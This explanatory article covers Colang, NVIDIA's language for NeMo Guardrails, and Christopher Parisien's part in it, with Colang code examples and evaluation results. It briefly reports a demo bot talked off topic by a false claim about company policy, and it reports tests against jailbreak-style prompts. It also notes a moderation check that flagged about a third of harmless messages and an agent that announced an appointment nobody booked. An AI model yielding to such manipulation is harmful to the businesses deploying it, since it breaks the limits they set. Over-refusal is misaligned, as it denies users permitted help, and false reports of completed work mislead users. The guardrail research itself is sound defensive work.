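# Christopher Parisien and Colang, NVIDIA's language for programming chatbot guardrails

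## Parisien's part in Colang and the case for a dedicated language

Colang is a small programming language for describing how a conversation with a chatbot should go and which checks it must pass. The chip maker NVIDIA released it in April 2023 as part of NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit for controlling applications that use large language models. A large language model (LLM) is trained on text and generates a reply to the text it receives, called the prompt, which includes any standing instructions from the developer. Christopher Parisien, a research manager at NVIDIA, wrote the paper that describes Colang with four colleagues, and he co-wrote an earlier paper that supplied its central idea.

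A company that puts an LLM on its customer service page usually wants it to discuss the company's products and avoid politics. The toolkit handles this with rails, or guardrails, which are specific ways of controlling what an LLM application accepts, says or does. In Colang, a developer writes a rail as one or more flows. A flow is a sequence of messages, events and actions, with optional branches. An action is an operation, such as a Python function that performs a check. A program called the runtime sits between the user and the model and applies the flows during the conversation.

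In an example NVIDIA gave at launch, the developer writes `define user express greeting` and lists "Hi", "Hello!" and "Hey there!" underneath. A flow can then contain the line `user express greeting`, followed by lines for what the bot should do next. "Express greeting" is a canonical form, a short, plain-language description of what a message means. A message the developer never listed, such as "good morning", should get the same canonical form because it resembles the listed ones.

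### Parisien's work at NVIDIA

Parisien studied linguistics and worked on an older kind of chatbot before he turned to LLMs. He earned a mathematics degree at Waterloo in 2006 and a doctorate in computational linguistics at Toronto, according to the University of Waterloo's *NVIDIA Lecture* (2025), the notice for a talk that February. He then helped build the first generation of mainstream chatbots, developed systems for understanding medical records, and served as chief technology officer of NexJ Health, a health platform for patients. The notice gives his title as Senior Manager of Applied Research. NVIDIA's *Christopher Parisien*, an undated and presumably older author biography, describes him as an applied scientist working on conversational AI for healthcare.

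His page in the ACL Anthology, the archive of computational linguistics papers, *Christopher Parisien*, lists a 2011 paper on verbs, nothing for the next decade, and then work on dialogue and guardrails from 2022. The most important of these papers for Colang are one from 2022 on canonical forms and the toolkit paper, *NeMo Guardrails* by Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023), on which Parisien is fourth of five authors. Much of his later work controls a model by other means, such as safety datasets, separate models that judge content, and adjustments to a model's internal activations. He also wrote NVIDIA's risk framework for advanced models with three co-authors. That framework, *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* by Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), lists NeMo Guardrails among the tools for reducing how often a hazard occurs.

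Parisien does not seem to have given his own views on Colang in any talk, post or interview. Waterloo announced his 2025 lecture as an introduction to NeMo Guardrails and did not mention Colang. The arguments below therefore belong to him and his co-authors jointly, or to NVIDIA.

### From intents to canonical forms

Before LLMs, a developer building a flight-booking chatbot began by listing intents, which are labels such as `book_flight`, and slots, which are details such as the destination. A classifier assigned each user message to one intent, and a separate dialogue manager picked the next step. Changing the design meant revising the labels and often the training examples.

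In *Prompt Learning for Domain Adaptation in Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Sreedhar and Parisien (2022) argued that intent labels tend to be terse and that a model that has learned them has trouble with a new subject. (Makesh Sreedhar, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, did the work as an intern at NVIDIA.) They proposed that a language model should generate a descriptive phrase instead, such as "transfer money to bank account" for `transfer_money`. They called these phrases "canonical forms", a term from semantic parsing, the translation of sentences into logical expressions, where experts write grammar rules to produce such paraphrases. They devised their phrases by hand, without a grammar, and aimed for a middle length because very long labels make a language model more likely to invent things.

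Sreedhar and Parisien used p-tuning, which freezes the language model's weights and trains a small auxiliary network to produce vectors that are placed in front of the text. These vectors don't correspond to words. They used 100 of them, from a network of 14 million parameters, with three Megatron-GPT models of 345 million, 1.3 billion and 5 billion parameters. The user's message and the word "intent:" followed the vectors, and the model completed the line. Because the completion often differed in wording from the reference label, they compared its numerical representation with that of every label on a fixed list and counted the nearest one as the prediction.

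On subjects the models had seen in training, the gain was modest. On the Schema Guided Dialogue dataset, a collection of conversations about travel, weather and similar tasks, the smallest Megatron model reached an accuracy of 0.87, against 0.88 for BERT-Large, a widely used classifier. The largest Megatron model reached 0.95. Megatron also learned faster from few examples. With 30 examples per intent, the smallest model scored 0.84 and BERT scored 0.773.

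The more telling test held whole subjects out of training. For the 5-billion-parameter model, Sreedhar and Parisien report these accuracies:

| Held-out subject | Related subject in training | No examples | 10 examples | 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus booking | Flight booking | 0.787 | 0.942 | 0.975 |
| Hotel reservation | Restaurant reservation | 0.467 | 0.939 | 0.970 |
| Smart-home devices | None | 0.022 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
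| Media playback | None | 0.012 | 0.68 | 0.89 |

After training on flights, the model could produce a sensible label for a bus trip. On unfamiliar subjects it was close to random until it had some examples. The paper gives no BERT figures for these held-out subjects, on the grounds that a classifier can only return labels it has learned. That is right for the results with no examples, but it leaves open how BERT would have done with 50.

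The wording of canonical forms greatly affected the results. When a flight search was labeled "search tickets for flight one way", the 5-billion-parameter model scored 0.21 on bus bookings with no bus examples, because it had learned to associate the word "ticket" with flights. Changing the label to "search for flights one way" raised the score to 0.787. Adding ten bus examples also fixed most of the problem, raising the smallest model's score from 0.08 to 0.76 even with the original label. Canonical forms therefore need careful design, even though they look like ordinary English. Sreedhar and Parisien advise using similar verbs for similar actions and keeping to typical verb phrases.

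Rebedea and colleagues made the canonical form a key mechanism of Colang but did not use p-tuning. Their 2023 toolkit puts the developer's example messages into the prompt, and a general-purpose LLM uses them as a guide to write the canonical form for a new message. They planned to release p-tuned models for this task later. The 2022 accuracies are therefore evidence for the idea but little evidence of how well Colang implements it.

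The NeMo Guardrails paper distinguishes canonical forms from intents, which form a closed set for a classifier. An LLM generates canonical forms, guided by the ones the developer has written, so the set has no fixed limit. This helps when a message fits no flow. If a travel company has written a flow for bus tickets and a user asks for a flight, the LLM should generate a similar sequence of steps on its own.

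Open-ended labels also have a drawback, because requests with the same meaning can be labelled differently. *Unsupervised Extraction of Dialogue Policies from Conversations* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien, 2024) describes a method for recovering typical conversation paths from recorded customer service chats, as starting points that a designer could refine, for instance into Colang flows. Two customers asking where their order was could end up with different labels, "request order progress" and "inquire location of order", so the method needed a clustering step to merge them. Slides for a conference tutorial that Parisien co-authored, *ACL 2025 Tutorial LLM Guardrails Security Dialogue Rails* (2025), call the canonical form a "fancy term to denote intents in a conversation". A canonical form does do the same job as an intent, but the two differ in who writes the label and whether the list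 of labels is finite.

### Why a language

By 2023 developers already had several ways to keep an LLM within bounds, which Rebedea and colleagues review in their paper before presenting their own. Model providers mostly rely on training, which produces what the paper calls embedded rails. This training requires many prompts and responses labeled by people, and application developers cannot easily change the result at runtime. A bank that decides to stop discussing mortgages, for example, will not have a retrained model the next day. The difficulty of making changes at runtime is a stronger objection than the cost of labeling, since the paper also mentions training on feedback from an AI, which needs no human labels.

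Rebedea and colleagues call prompting the most common way to add custom rules. The developer adds text before or after the user's message that tells the model how to behave, and this text is quick to change. Their review lists no faults in prompting, but one can infer an objection from their design, which uses a separate program to interpret and enforce the rules: the model may not follow instructions in a prompt.

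Older chatbot tools, such as Rasa and Google's DialogFlow, give tight control because a designer fixes every state of the conversation and every reply in advance. This also makes them rigid and laborious to build and update. In an appendix, the authors add that flow charts, state machines and frame-based systems (which steer a conversation by filling in the blanks of a form) are poorly suited to the flexible conversations people have with LLMs. They offer no comparison to support this judgment, and a Colang flow is not very far from a flow chart. In its technical launch post, NVIDIA compared the system to a traditional dialogue manager and suggested thinking of flows as a tree or a graph. Colang differs from the older tools mainly when a conversation leaves the written flows, because the LLM then generates the next step.

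These points support a runtime that combines fixed paths with a generative model, but they don't by themselves justify a new language, because the same runtime could presumably read Python objects or a configuration file. The best reason for a new language in the 2023 paper seems to be that an LLM can write Colang too. The toolkit's prompts give the conversation so far in Colang syntax, along with examples, and the model continues in that syntax. The runtime can then read the model's proposed next step the same way it reads the developer's rules.

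Rebedea and colleagues claim three advantages for rails of this kind: developers define them, people can read them, and they do not depend on a particular LLM. The last is only partly true, because a developer can keep the same flows when changing models, but the toolkit needs different prompts for different models. They concede that learning a new language is not easy, and say this is why Colang mixes English with Python. They write that anyone who knows Python should feel confident with Colang after a few examples, even without an explanation. They may be right, but their evaluation covers only how well the rails work and not how quickly developers learn to write them.

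Some of the same people soon took a different view of readability in *CantTalkAboutThis* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues, 2024), with Parisien as last author. Comparing their new method with NeMo Guardrails, they describe rules in natural language as "more accessible and intuitive" than a domain-specific language, a small programming language made for one kind of task. They built a dataset of 1,080 synthetic dialogues on nine subjects, inserted remarks meant to lead the chatbot off topic, and trained a model on the dialogues from seven of the subjects. On conversations about banking, which was not in the training data, NVIDIA's 43-billion-parameter model deflected 23% of such remarks before this training and 99% after it. GPT-4 Turbo deflected 74%. The researchers acknowledge that the synthetic remarks were rather simple, and every model did worse on remarks written by human experts.

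In this approach, the rule stays in the prompt, where the developer can change it at any time, and training only teaches the model to follow such rules in general. The 2023 comparison does not include this combination, but it removes much of the case for using Colang to set simple topic limits. The case for flows is stronger for procedures that branch or call outside programs, which the topic experiment did not test. The 2025 tutorial slides allow for both views, describing Colang as "a flexible dialogue modelling language" and later assuming that developers will define task-oriented chatbots in natural language.

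### The April 2023 launch

NVIDIA announced the toolkit on 25 April 2023, some months before the paper appeared. In a technical post for developers, NVIDIA said the goal of Colang was to provide a readable, extensible way to control a bot's behavior with natural language. Jonathan Cohen, NVIDIA's vice president of applied research and the paper's fifth author, wrote the announcement for a wider audience, *Right on Track*. He did not mention Colang by name, but promised that virtually every software developer could use the toolkit without machine learning expertise and add a new rule with "a few lines of code."

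Both posts sorted rails into topical, safety and security. Topical rails keep a conversation on its subject, so that a customer service assistant does not answer questions about the weather. Safety rails are meant to make responses accurate and appropriate, for example by filtering out unwanted language. Security rails restrict an application to outside services known to be safe. The paper later divided rails by how they work. Its topical rails steer the dialogue through flows, and its "execution rails" call Python functions, including those that check for falsehoods or harmful content. Topical rails rely mostly on Colang, while in a safety check Colang mainly determines when the Python code runs and what happens afterward.

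In AIwire's *Nvidia's AI Safety Tool Protects Against Bot Hallucinations*, Cohen said the system is programmable because the developer should have "total control over what this logic is". Developers have that control over the flows, which they write and can inspect, but not over the whole system. An LLM still assigns the canonical form and phrases most replies, and several of the safety checks work by asking an LLM a question. Karl Freund, an analyst at Cambrian AI, considered this reliance on an LLM unavoidable, saying in TechTarget's *Nvidia NeMo Guardrails addresses trust concerns with AI bots* that nobody would solve the problem "by writing C code" and that it takes an LLM to constrain an LLM.

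The paper, which Cohen co-wrote, is more cautious than the launch. Rebedea and colleagues write that their approach "is not a perfect solution" and advise developers to avoid using the toolkit on its own where possible, especially for safety. They recommend programmable rails as a supplement to those trained into the model. They also ask developers to test their rails thoroughly before deploying an application, and note that the toolkit's five sample applications demonstrate how to build rails and are not ready-made safety features. An outside review of guardrail methods, *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026), cautions that the protection such toolkits provide depends critically on the reliability of each check.

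## How Colang 1.0 steers a conversation, and how it was tested

Rebedea and colleagues tested Colang 1.0, the first version of the language, which is still the toolkit's default according to NVIDIA's *Colang Guide*. Suppose a bank wants its assistant to decline political questions and to check a customer's limit before confirming a transfer. The made-up example below shows the main parts of Colang 1.0, using only constructs from NVIDIA's *Colang 1.0 Language Syntax*.

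```
define user ask about politics
  "Who should I vote for?"
  "Is the government doing a good job?"

define user request transfer
  "I want to send money to someone"
  "Transfer 200 dollars to my sister"

define bot decline political question
  "I can't discuss politics, but I can help with your accounts."

define bot refuse transfer over limit
  "That amount is above your transfer limit."

define flow politics
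  user ask about politics
  bot decline political question

define flow transfer
  user request transfer
  $allowed = execute check_transfer_limit
  if not $allowed
    bot refuse transfer over limit
  else
    bot confirm transfer
```

The `define user` blocks work as in NVIDIA's greeting example. A `define bot` block stores the text of a reply, and if the developer lists several texts, the runtime picks one at random. `bot confirm transfer` has no such block, so the LLM has to write that reply.

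The word `execute` calls `check_transfer_limit`, a Python function that the bank's programmers write outside Colang. Such functions can read the conversation, so this one could take the amount from the customer's message, look up the limit and return true or false. The runtime stores the result in `$allowed`. The guard condition `if not $allowed` sends the conversation down the refusal branch when the check fails. Variables in Colang 1.0 are global, so another flow that sets `$allowed` will overwrite the value.

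The flow leaves out the transfer itself, which would need a second action. For longer procedures, a developer can use `when` to branch on the customer's next message and subflows to hold steps that several flows share, such as logging in.

### From message to reply in three steps

Suppose a customer writes, "Could you wire $5,000 to my landlord?" The developer never listed this sentence.

In the first step, the runtime finds the five stored samples that most resemble the new message. It builds a prompt from general instructions, a sample conversation, those five samples with their canonical forms, and the current conversation in Colang syntax. The LLM continues the text, ideally with `request transfer`. In the example in NVIDIA's *Core Colang Concepts*, the model also predicted the bot's reply, but the runtime kept only the first line.

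The second step is to decide what to do. The runtime finds a flow that begins with `user request transfer`, so it does not consult the LLM. It runs the limit check, waits for the result and takes the matching branch. If no flow covered the customer's request, the runtime would put the five most relevant flows into a prompt and ask the LLM to propose a next step. The developer's flows take precedence over such proposals because they have priority 1 by default, while the built-in flow that asks for a proposal has priority 0.9, according to NVIDIA's *Colang Architecture Guide*.

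The third step produces the reply. A customer over the limit gets the stored sentence. For a customer within the limit, the LLM writes a confirmation, guided by the label `confirm transfer` and any similar bot messages the developer has stored. Rebedea and colleagues set the model's temperature, which controls how much its output varies, to 0 for the first two steps and to 0.7 or 1 for replies. A bank would probably prefer a stored sentence for the confirmation too, because the LLM could misstate the amount. The stored sentence could use a variable to give the amount.

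After an action or a reply, the runtime looks for another next step and stops when there is none. The deterministic parts and the parts that depend on a model divide like this:

| Part of the process | What decides | Deterministic? |
|---|---|---|
| Labeling the message | LLM, guided by similar samples | No |
| Next step when a flow matches | The developer's flow | Yes |
| Next step when no flow matches | LLM, guided by similar flows | No |
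| Limit check and guard condition | Python function and Colang | Yes, unless the function calls a model |
| Reply with stored text | The developer's text | Yes, apart from a random choice among several |
| Reply without stored text | LLM | No |

NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process* describes a setting that lets a developer remove the LLM from the step in the first row and assign the canonical form of the closest stored sample instead. The step still depends on a learned model to measure similarity, but that model needs much less compute than the LLM.

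### When the model misreads a message

As the table shows, Colang still relies partly on prompting. The runtime uses a prompt to determine which flow to start. Once a flow starts, the developer's rule holds regardless of what the LLM would otherwise have done.

A customer might write, "My landlord needs $5,000 by Friday, can you sort it out?" If the LLM labels this `ask about rent`, no flow matches, so the limit check does not start and the LLM proposes the next step. It may propose the check, since the transfer flow is probably among the examples in its prompt, or it may go straight to a confirmation. A bank would therefore want its payment system to enforce the limit as well. If a check must run every time, the developer can begin a flow with `user ...`, which matches any message, whatever its label. Rebedea and colleagues use this form for their check on incoming messages.

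Still, labeling a message may be easier for a model than holding to an instruction while a user argues against it. In an example from NVIDIA's *Topical Rails*, a demonstration assistant called ABC Bot answers employees' questions about company policy. With only general instructions in its prompt, it declined to explain how to cook an apple pie. When the user claimed that the company policy included two apple pie recipes and asked for the first, the bot began to cooperate. NVIDIA then added the canonical form `ask about cooking`, with two sample questions about pasta, and a flow that refuses such questions. The LLM gave the apple pie message that label, and the bot refused.

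The comparison uses a single message, and it is uneven because NVIDIA added a rule about cooking only to the flows. A sentence about cooking in the instructions might have worked too. NVIDIA also warns that how well such rails perform depends strongly on the number and quality of the samples.

### The dialog tests

Rebedea and colleagues measured how often the labeling goes wrong. They took a public collection of banking questions sorted into 77 intents, and gave each intent a canonical form and a simple flow. They tested the result on 231 messages, three per intent, and varied the number of sample messages the runtime could search. These are some of their accuracies:

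| Model | Samples stored per intent | Canonical form | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | All | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| text-davinci-003 | Three | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| text-davinci-003 | One | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, exact wording required | All | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, similar wording accepted | All | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| falcon-7b-instruct, exact wording required | All | 0.70 | 0.75 |

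With one sample per intent, as in some quick demonstrations, text-davinci-003 mislabeled half the messages. Rebedea and colleagues recommend at least three samples, but with three the model still mislabeled about a third.

The low score for gpt-3.5-turbo came largely from wording canonical forms differently from the developer, because a flow needs the exact phrase. The remedy was to replace an unfamiliar label with the most similar one on the developer's list, if their similarity was above 0.6. On a second dataset, of small talk, this raised the model's accuracy only from 0.44 to 0.56, so wording was not its only problem. The remedy also brings back something close to the fixed list of intents that canonical forms were supposed to loosen.

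In nearly every row, the next step is more accurate than the label. Some mislabeled messages evidently still led to the right response, presumably because the LLM proposed it. That is reassuring for a flow that only picks a reply, but less so for the bank's transfer flow, where the LLM could produce the right reply without running the required limit check.

These results are from 2023, and the models tested were soon out of date. NVIDIA's *Evaluate NeMo Guardrails Library Performance* dates the first tests to June 2023 and adds two Google models from March 2024. On the banking messages, gemini-1.0-pro labeled 89% correctly and text-bison 85%. Current models would probably do better. A more compact prompt also raised text-davinci-003's accuracy from 77% to 86%, a larger gain than many changes of model would bring.

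### The safety tests

The best-known figures in the 2023 paper come from a moderation test. Rebedea and colleagues used 100 ordinary requests and 100 harmful prompts, chosen from those that people had rated most successful at getting bad answers out of a model. An input rail checked each prompt and an output rail checked each reply. A refusal by the model itself also counted as blocking.

Without rails, text-davinci-003 blocked 24% of the harmful prompts. The input rail alone raised this to 87%, and both rails together raised it to 97%, but they also blocked 5% of the ordinary requests. For gpt-3.5-turbo, which had more safety training, the rails raised the share of harmful prompts blocked from 93% to about 99%, or about six more of the 100 prompts, and blocked 2% of ordinary requests.

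Colang had little to do with either gain. The input check is a Python function that prompts an LLM to judge, yes or no, whether the user's message would lead a language model to break moderation policies. In the output check, the LLM judges, also yes or no, whether the reply is "legal, ethical and not harmful to any person". Colang determines when the checks run and what happens when one fails, using the same `if not $allowed` pattern as the bank's transfer flow. A Python program that ran the same checks at the same points should get the same results.

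NVIDIA's documentation gives lower figures, also dated June 2023. In those tests, text-davinci-003 blocked 80% of harmful prompts and gpt-3.5-turbo blocked 70%. The 70% figure is lower than the one the paper reports for gpt-3.5-turbo without rails. NVIDIA drew these prompts at random instead of taking the worst-rated ones, and does not say whether a model's own refusals count, so the two sets of figures may not measure the same thing.

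Such a check also seems to block harmless messages more often than the paper's test suggests. In January 2024 NVIDIA ran a yes-or-no check with a longer prompt on ToxicChat, a set of 10,165 messages of which about 7% are harmful. The check caught 85% of the harmful messages, but only 16% of the messages it flagged were harmful. NVIDIA's figures imply that it flagged roughly a third of the harmless messages, behavior that NVIDIA called "overly defensive".

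Two further checks work in a similar way. To check facts, the LLM judges whether a source text supports an answer. Rebedea and colleagues report about 80% accuracy on a test in which half the answers were deliberately falsified. To catch invented answers, the runtime asks the model the same question several times and then asks it whether the answers agree. This check was tested on 20 questions with a false premise, such as one about the founding of a nonexistent undersea city. The model text-davinci-003 answered all of them, and the check caught 70%. With gpt-3.5-turbo, which declined 65% of the questions on its own, the check raised the share declined or caught to 95% according to the paper and 90% according to NVIDIA's documentation, a difference of one question.

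### Flows compared with prompts

None of these tests shows whether a flow works better than the same rule in a prompt. Rebedea and colleagues did not write the 77 banking rules into a system prompt and test it on the same messages. Later researchers have made some progress on this comparison, but very little on how easily developers learn Colang.

Shayanfar, Luo and colleagues (2025) made the closest comparison in *CoDial*. They used GPT-4o to turn diagrams of customer service procedures into code in the newer Colang 2.0, and GPT-4o-mini to run the conversations. They tested the system on STAR, a collection of recorded conversations in which a person played the assistant and followed a set procedure. With the Colang logic, the system chose the same next action as that person 60.1% of the time. This fell to 47.0% when they replaced the part that chooses the next action with simplified procedures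 in the model's prompt.

This result supports flows, but Shayanfar and colleagues had told GPT-4o exactly how to structure the code, including how to track what the customer had already provided. When GPT-4o wrote Colang from documentation excerpts without this guidance, accuracy was 36.1%, worse than with the procedures in the prompt. The structure of the program seems to matter more than the language, and the researchers write that another programmatic approach could replace Colang.

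Balaji, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond IVR*, did not use Colang, but their experiment isolates the general idea better. They gave one version of a customer service agent the whole procedure in a single system prompt. In the other version, a program tracked the current step, showed the model only the instructions and tools for that step, and chose the next one by rule. A conversation scored zero if the agent missed, added or misordered any call to a tool, and otherwise scored the share of correct details in those calls. The results for GPT-4o were:

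| Situation | Whole procedure in the prompt | Program tracks the step |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing goes wrong | 0.871 | 0.873 |
| A tool fails | 0.511 | 0.857 |
| The customer leaves out required information | 0.309 | 0.530 |
| Average over three kinds of business | 0.564 | 0.717 |

When everything went smoothly, GPT-4o gained nothing from the program. It did better with the program when a tool failed or information was missing, because the agent with the long prompt often carried on regardless. In the bank example, that agent would make the transfer even though the limit check had returned an error. Two other models gained more on average. GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.437 to 0.649, which is above GPT-4o without the program, and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose from 0.253 to 0.578 and improved even when nothing went wrong. Llama 3.3 gained less than GPT-4o, rising from 0.252 to 0.330. All these models are old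 now, and a stronger one may need less help. The researchers work at Observe.AI, which runs agents of the second kind for its clients, so they had an interest in the outcome.

*clem:todd* (2025), by contrast, reports that dividing a dialogue system into modules appeared to reduce task success in its benchmark, and suggests this was because each module saw only part of the conversation. This may apply less to Colang 1.0, whose prompt for labeling a message includes the conversation so far. *FlowAgent* (2025) raises another concern, that rule-based control achieves strong compliance but often limits the model's ability to adapt. It describes prompt-based control as flexible but prone to errors such as announcing an appointment that nobody booked.

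NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* also makes a comparison with a system prompt. Adding rails raised the share of policy violations detected from 75% to 98.9%. But those rails were separately trained checking models, with no dialog flows, so the result doesn't help decide whether to write a procedure in Colang.

In *Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning* (2024), Bocklisch, Werkmeister and colleagues studied a design much like Colang's at the chatbot company Rasa. An LLM translates the conversation into a small language, which then drives fixed business logic. They report that building chatbots this way took developers significantly less effort than with intent-based tools, but they did not compare it with writing a prompt. Shayanfar and colleagues showed two samples of generated Colang to three people who had never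 seen the language. After looking at 50 conversation samples, the three were moderately confident they could understand the code. They did not write or repair any Colang, so the 2023 claim that Python programmers will pick it up after a few examples remains untested.

### The cost of three steps

Rebedea and colleagues estimate that their method takes about three times as long as a plain model call and costs about three times as much. Each step needs the result of the one before, so the runtime cannot send the calls together. They argue that some developers will accept this for a safer and more controllable assistant, that computing costs will fall, and that smaller models can handle much of the processing. Their banking results partly support the last point, since falcon-7b-instruct, with 7 billion parameters, came within 0.07 of text-davinci-003 on labels.

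The threefold figure applies to a message that needs the LLM at every step. In NVIDIA's example, "Hello!" has both a flow and stored replies, so it takes only one call, which lasts 0.48 seconds. That call still uses 524 tokens (the word fragments that models process), nearly all of them for the long prompt. "What is the capital of France?" has neither, so it takes three calls and 1.79 seconds. By the same count, the bank's assistant would need one call to decline a political question, two to confirm a transfer in its own words, and three to answer a question outside its flows. Moderating the input and output with an LLM adds two calls.

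Rebedea and colleagues were also looking into using a single model call to produce the canonical form, next step and reply together, which the toolkit now offers as an option. If a developer's flow matches, the runtime uses the flow's next step instead of the model's, and makes a second call only if that step has no stored reply. NVIDIA found that text-davinci-003 labeled 75% of the banking messages correctly with a single call, compared with 77% with separate calls.

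## What Colang 2.0 changed and why

Colang 1.0 is best suited to applications like the bank's assistant, which exchanges written messages with one customer at a time. In February 2024 NVIDIA began to release its successor, Colang 2.0, with a new runtime and a largely new syntax.

NVIDIA lists the faults of Colang 1.0 in its Colang Guide. It has special constructs for text messages but not for speech, gestures or images. It cannot run several actions or flows at once, so an animated character could not change its posture while chatting. Its support for plain-language instructions to the model is limited, and it has no formal description. The runtime keeps no explicit object for the state of a conversation, and it slows down as events accumulate, though NVIDIA does not say by how much.

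Some of these limits would hardly affect a bank's text chatbot. They matter more for the other uses NVIDIA names, which include voice assistants, interactive avatars, game characters and autonomous agents. In these applications the LLM has to trigger actions and follow business processes as well as write text. The guide lists three widely adopted ways to do this. The model can write code that runs in an isolated environment, fill in a response template that a program can read, or use function calling, in which it returns a structured request to run a particular function. NVIDIA says only that a guardrails library should accommodate all three, and does not argue that Colang is better than any of them. This explains why the runtime had to become more general, but not why developers should write their logic in Colang.

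### Flows, events and actions

Colang 2.0 drops the special syntax for user and bot messages and builds everything from flows, events and actions. `user said "hi"` is now a flow in the standard library that waits for an event reporting that the user has finished an utterance, then compares the utterance's text with "hi". `bot say "Hello"` is another library flow that starts an action to deliver the text. Gestures work the same way, so a script can wait for `user gesture "wave"` just as it waits for a sentence.

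An action now produces one event when it starts and another when it finishes, and a flow can stop it in between, as NVIDIA's *Working with Actions* explains. A script can use `await` to wait for an action to finish, or `start` to begin it and carry on. A script can therefore have an avatar begin a wave and a greeting together, then respond to whichever ends first.

When flows run in parallel, two of them may react to the same message with different replies. The runtime then chooses the more specific match. In an example from NVIDIA's *More on Flows*, one flow waits for `user said "Hi"` and answers "Hello", while another waits for `user said something` and answers "Sure". A perfect match scores 1, and the runtime multiplies the score by 0.9 for each detail of the event that the flow doesn't specify. When the user says "Hi", the first flow scores 1 and the second scores 0.9, so the bot answers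 "Hello" and the second flow fails.

If the scores are equal, the runtime chooses at random. A bank with two equally specific flows for the same message would have an intermittent bug. The developer can prevent this by lowering the priority of one flow. Flows that should act together, such as one for smiling and one for speaking, can go into separate "interaction loops" so that they do not compete.

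### What developers have to do differently

All flows in Colang 1.0 are active by default. According to NVIDIA's *What's Changed*, a 2.0 script begins at a flow called `main`, and the developer must activate other flows explicitly. An activated flow restarts whenever it ends. In one of NVIDIA's examples, an activated greeting flow answers "Hi" every time, while a goodbye written directly into `main` works only once until the script is restarted. A rail has to keep monitoring the conversation, so it usually needs activation. Explicit activation makes it easier to see which rules are in force, but a refusal flow provides no protection if the developer forgets to activate it.

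A Colang 2.0 script must also activate the library flows that call the LLM, whereas in 1.0 defining a user intent is enough to have the model called. NVIDIA's *Make use of Large Language Models (LLM)* notes that the core language does not require an LLM. When the LLM flows are active, a message that exactly matches a listed example bypasses the model. Any other message goes to the LLM, which tries to match it to one of the intents the script is currently waiting for. In NVIDIA's demonstration, "hallo" counts as a greeting, while "How are you?" matches nothing and gets a stock reply. This matching is closer to the fixed intent lists of older chatbots than to the open-ended canonical forms of the 2023 paper.

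Variables are now local to a flow unless the developer declares them `global`, so one flow can no longer overwrite another's `$allowed` by accident. Scripts can import other files, and the standard library has modules for speech, LLM calls, timing, guardrails and avatars. The timing module, for example, lets a bot react when the user has been silent for 12 seconds.

Colang 2.0 calls Python functions with `await` instead of `execute`. `execute` always blocked the flow until the function finished, which NVIDIA calls "particularly troublesome" for anyone who wants to run several input rails in parallel. NVIDIA's *Python Actions* warns that functions still block by default in 2.0, and that the programmer has to mark slow ones with `execute_async=True`. NVIDIA's *Creating Actions* says this setting has no effect in 1.0. Release 0.15.0 of the toolkit, in 2025, added parallel rails to Colang 1.0,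 so parallel input checks are no longer much of a reason to switch, although parallel speech and gesture still are.

The runtime also returns an explicit state object after each turn, which the application passes back with the next message. This addresses one of the complaints about 1.0, but the arrangement may have changed since. GitPedia's *NVIDIA-NeMo/Guardrails* (2026) lists a breaking change in release 0.22.0, from May 2026, titled "Reject Colang 2.0 public runtime state", which suggests that the toolkit now restricts what an application can pass in.

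### The generation operator

Three dots in a 2.0 script mark a place where the LLM fills something in while the program runs. NVIDIA calls this the generation operator. In its simplest use it produces a value:

```
$user_name = ..."What is the name of the user? Return 'friend' if not available."
```

The model receives the instruction along with the conversation, and the runtime stores its answer in the variable. The operator is only partly new in 2.0, although NVIDIA presents it as new. A table in NVIDIA's *Extract User-provided Values* shows that 1.0 already accepted `$name = ...`, with the instruction in a comment on the line above. The larger change is that the operator can now stand alone in a flow and generate the rest of it.

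NVIDIA's *LLM Flows* demonstrates this with an assistant that discusses only cars. The `main` flow opens with English instructions telling the model to talk about cars, politely decline anything else, and write its answer as a `bot say` line. The flow then waits for a message and ends with three dots. NVIDIA says it offers this because a developer can never describe every path a conversation might take.

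That is true, but it turns the car assistant's topic limit back into an instruction in a prompt, and nothing else in the script would stop the assistant from giving a recipe for apple pie. NVIDIA acknowledges that developers have "no explicit control" over the format of the result and that the model will sometimes fail to produce what they wanted. It recommends giving more explicit instructions or checking the returned value, for example with `is_str()` to confirm that it is a string.

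Where the developer puts the operator determines how much less predictable the flow becomes. If the operator only extracts a value, the flow still fixes every later step, although a wrong value can send the conversation down the wrong branch. If it generates the rest of the flow, the model decides what happens. Colang 1.0 also left decisions to the model wherever no flow matched, but in 2.0 a reviewer can search a script for the three dots and for the library flows that call the model.

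### The bank example in Colang 2.0

The version below follows the structure of NVIDIA's examples for matching intents and extracting values. Its branches use the forms in *Flow control*, part of the language reference that NVIDIA now provides for Colang 2.0.

```
import core
import llm

flow main
  activate automating intent detection  # finds flows whose names start with "user"
  activate generating user intent for unhandled user utterance  # sends unlisted messages to the LLM
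  while True
    when user asked about politics
      bot say "I can't discuss politics, but I can help with your accounts."
    or when user requested transfer
      bot handle transfer
    or when unhandled user intent
      bot say "I can only help with transfers."

flow bot handle transfer
  $amount = ..."Return the amount the user wants to send, as a plain number. Return 0 if there is none."
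  $allowed = await CheckTransferLimitAction(amount=$amount)
  if not $allowed
    bot say "That amount is above your transfer limit."
  else
    bot say "I can send {$amount} dollars for you."

flow user asked about politics
  user said "Who should I vote for?"
    or user said "Is the government doing a good job?"

flow user requested transfer
  user said "I want to send money to someone"
    or user said "Transfer 200 dollars to my sister"
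```

The names follow NVIDIA's conventions, which use the past tense for what the user does, the imperative for what the bot does, and the ending "Action" for Python actions.

The order of events is easier to follow than in 1.0. A reader can start at `main` and see the three possible responses side by side, and the two `activate` lines show that the LLM will interpret messages. The amount also appears in the script, whereas in the 1.0 version the Python function had to find it in the conversation. The flow passes the amount to the check and then repeats it to the customer, so the two figures always agree.

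The last branch of `main` makes this version safer. In 1.0, a misread request, such as the one about the landlord's $5,000, could end in a confirmation with no limit check. Here the script gives a stored reply to any message that matches no intent, instead of having the LLM continue the conversation. As a result, the assistant cannot answer a question about opening hours. A bank could allow such answers by replacing the stored reply with the library flow `llm continue interaction`, but the LLM could then produce unscripted replies again.

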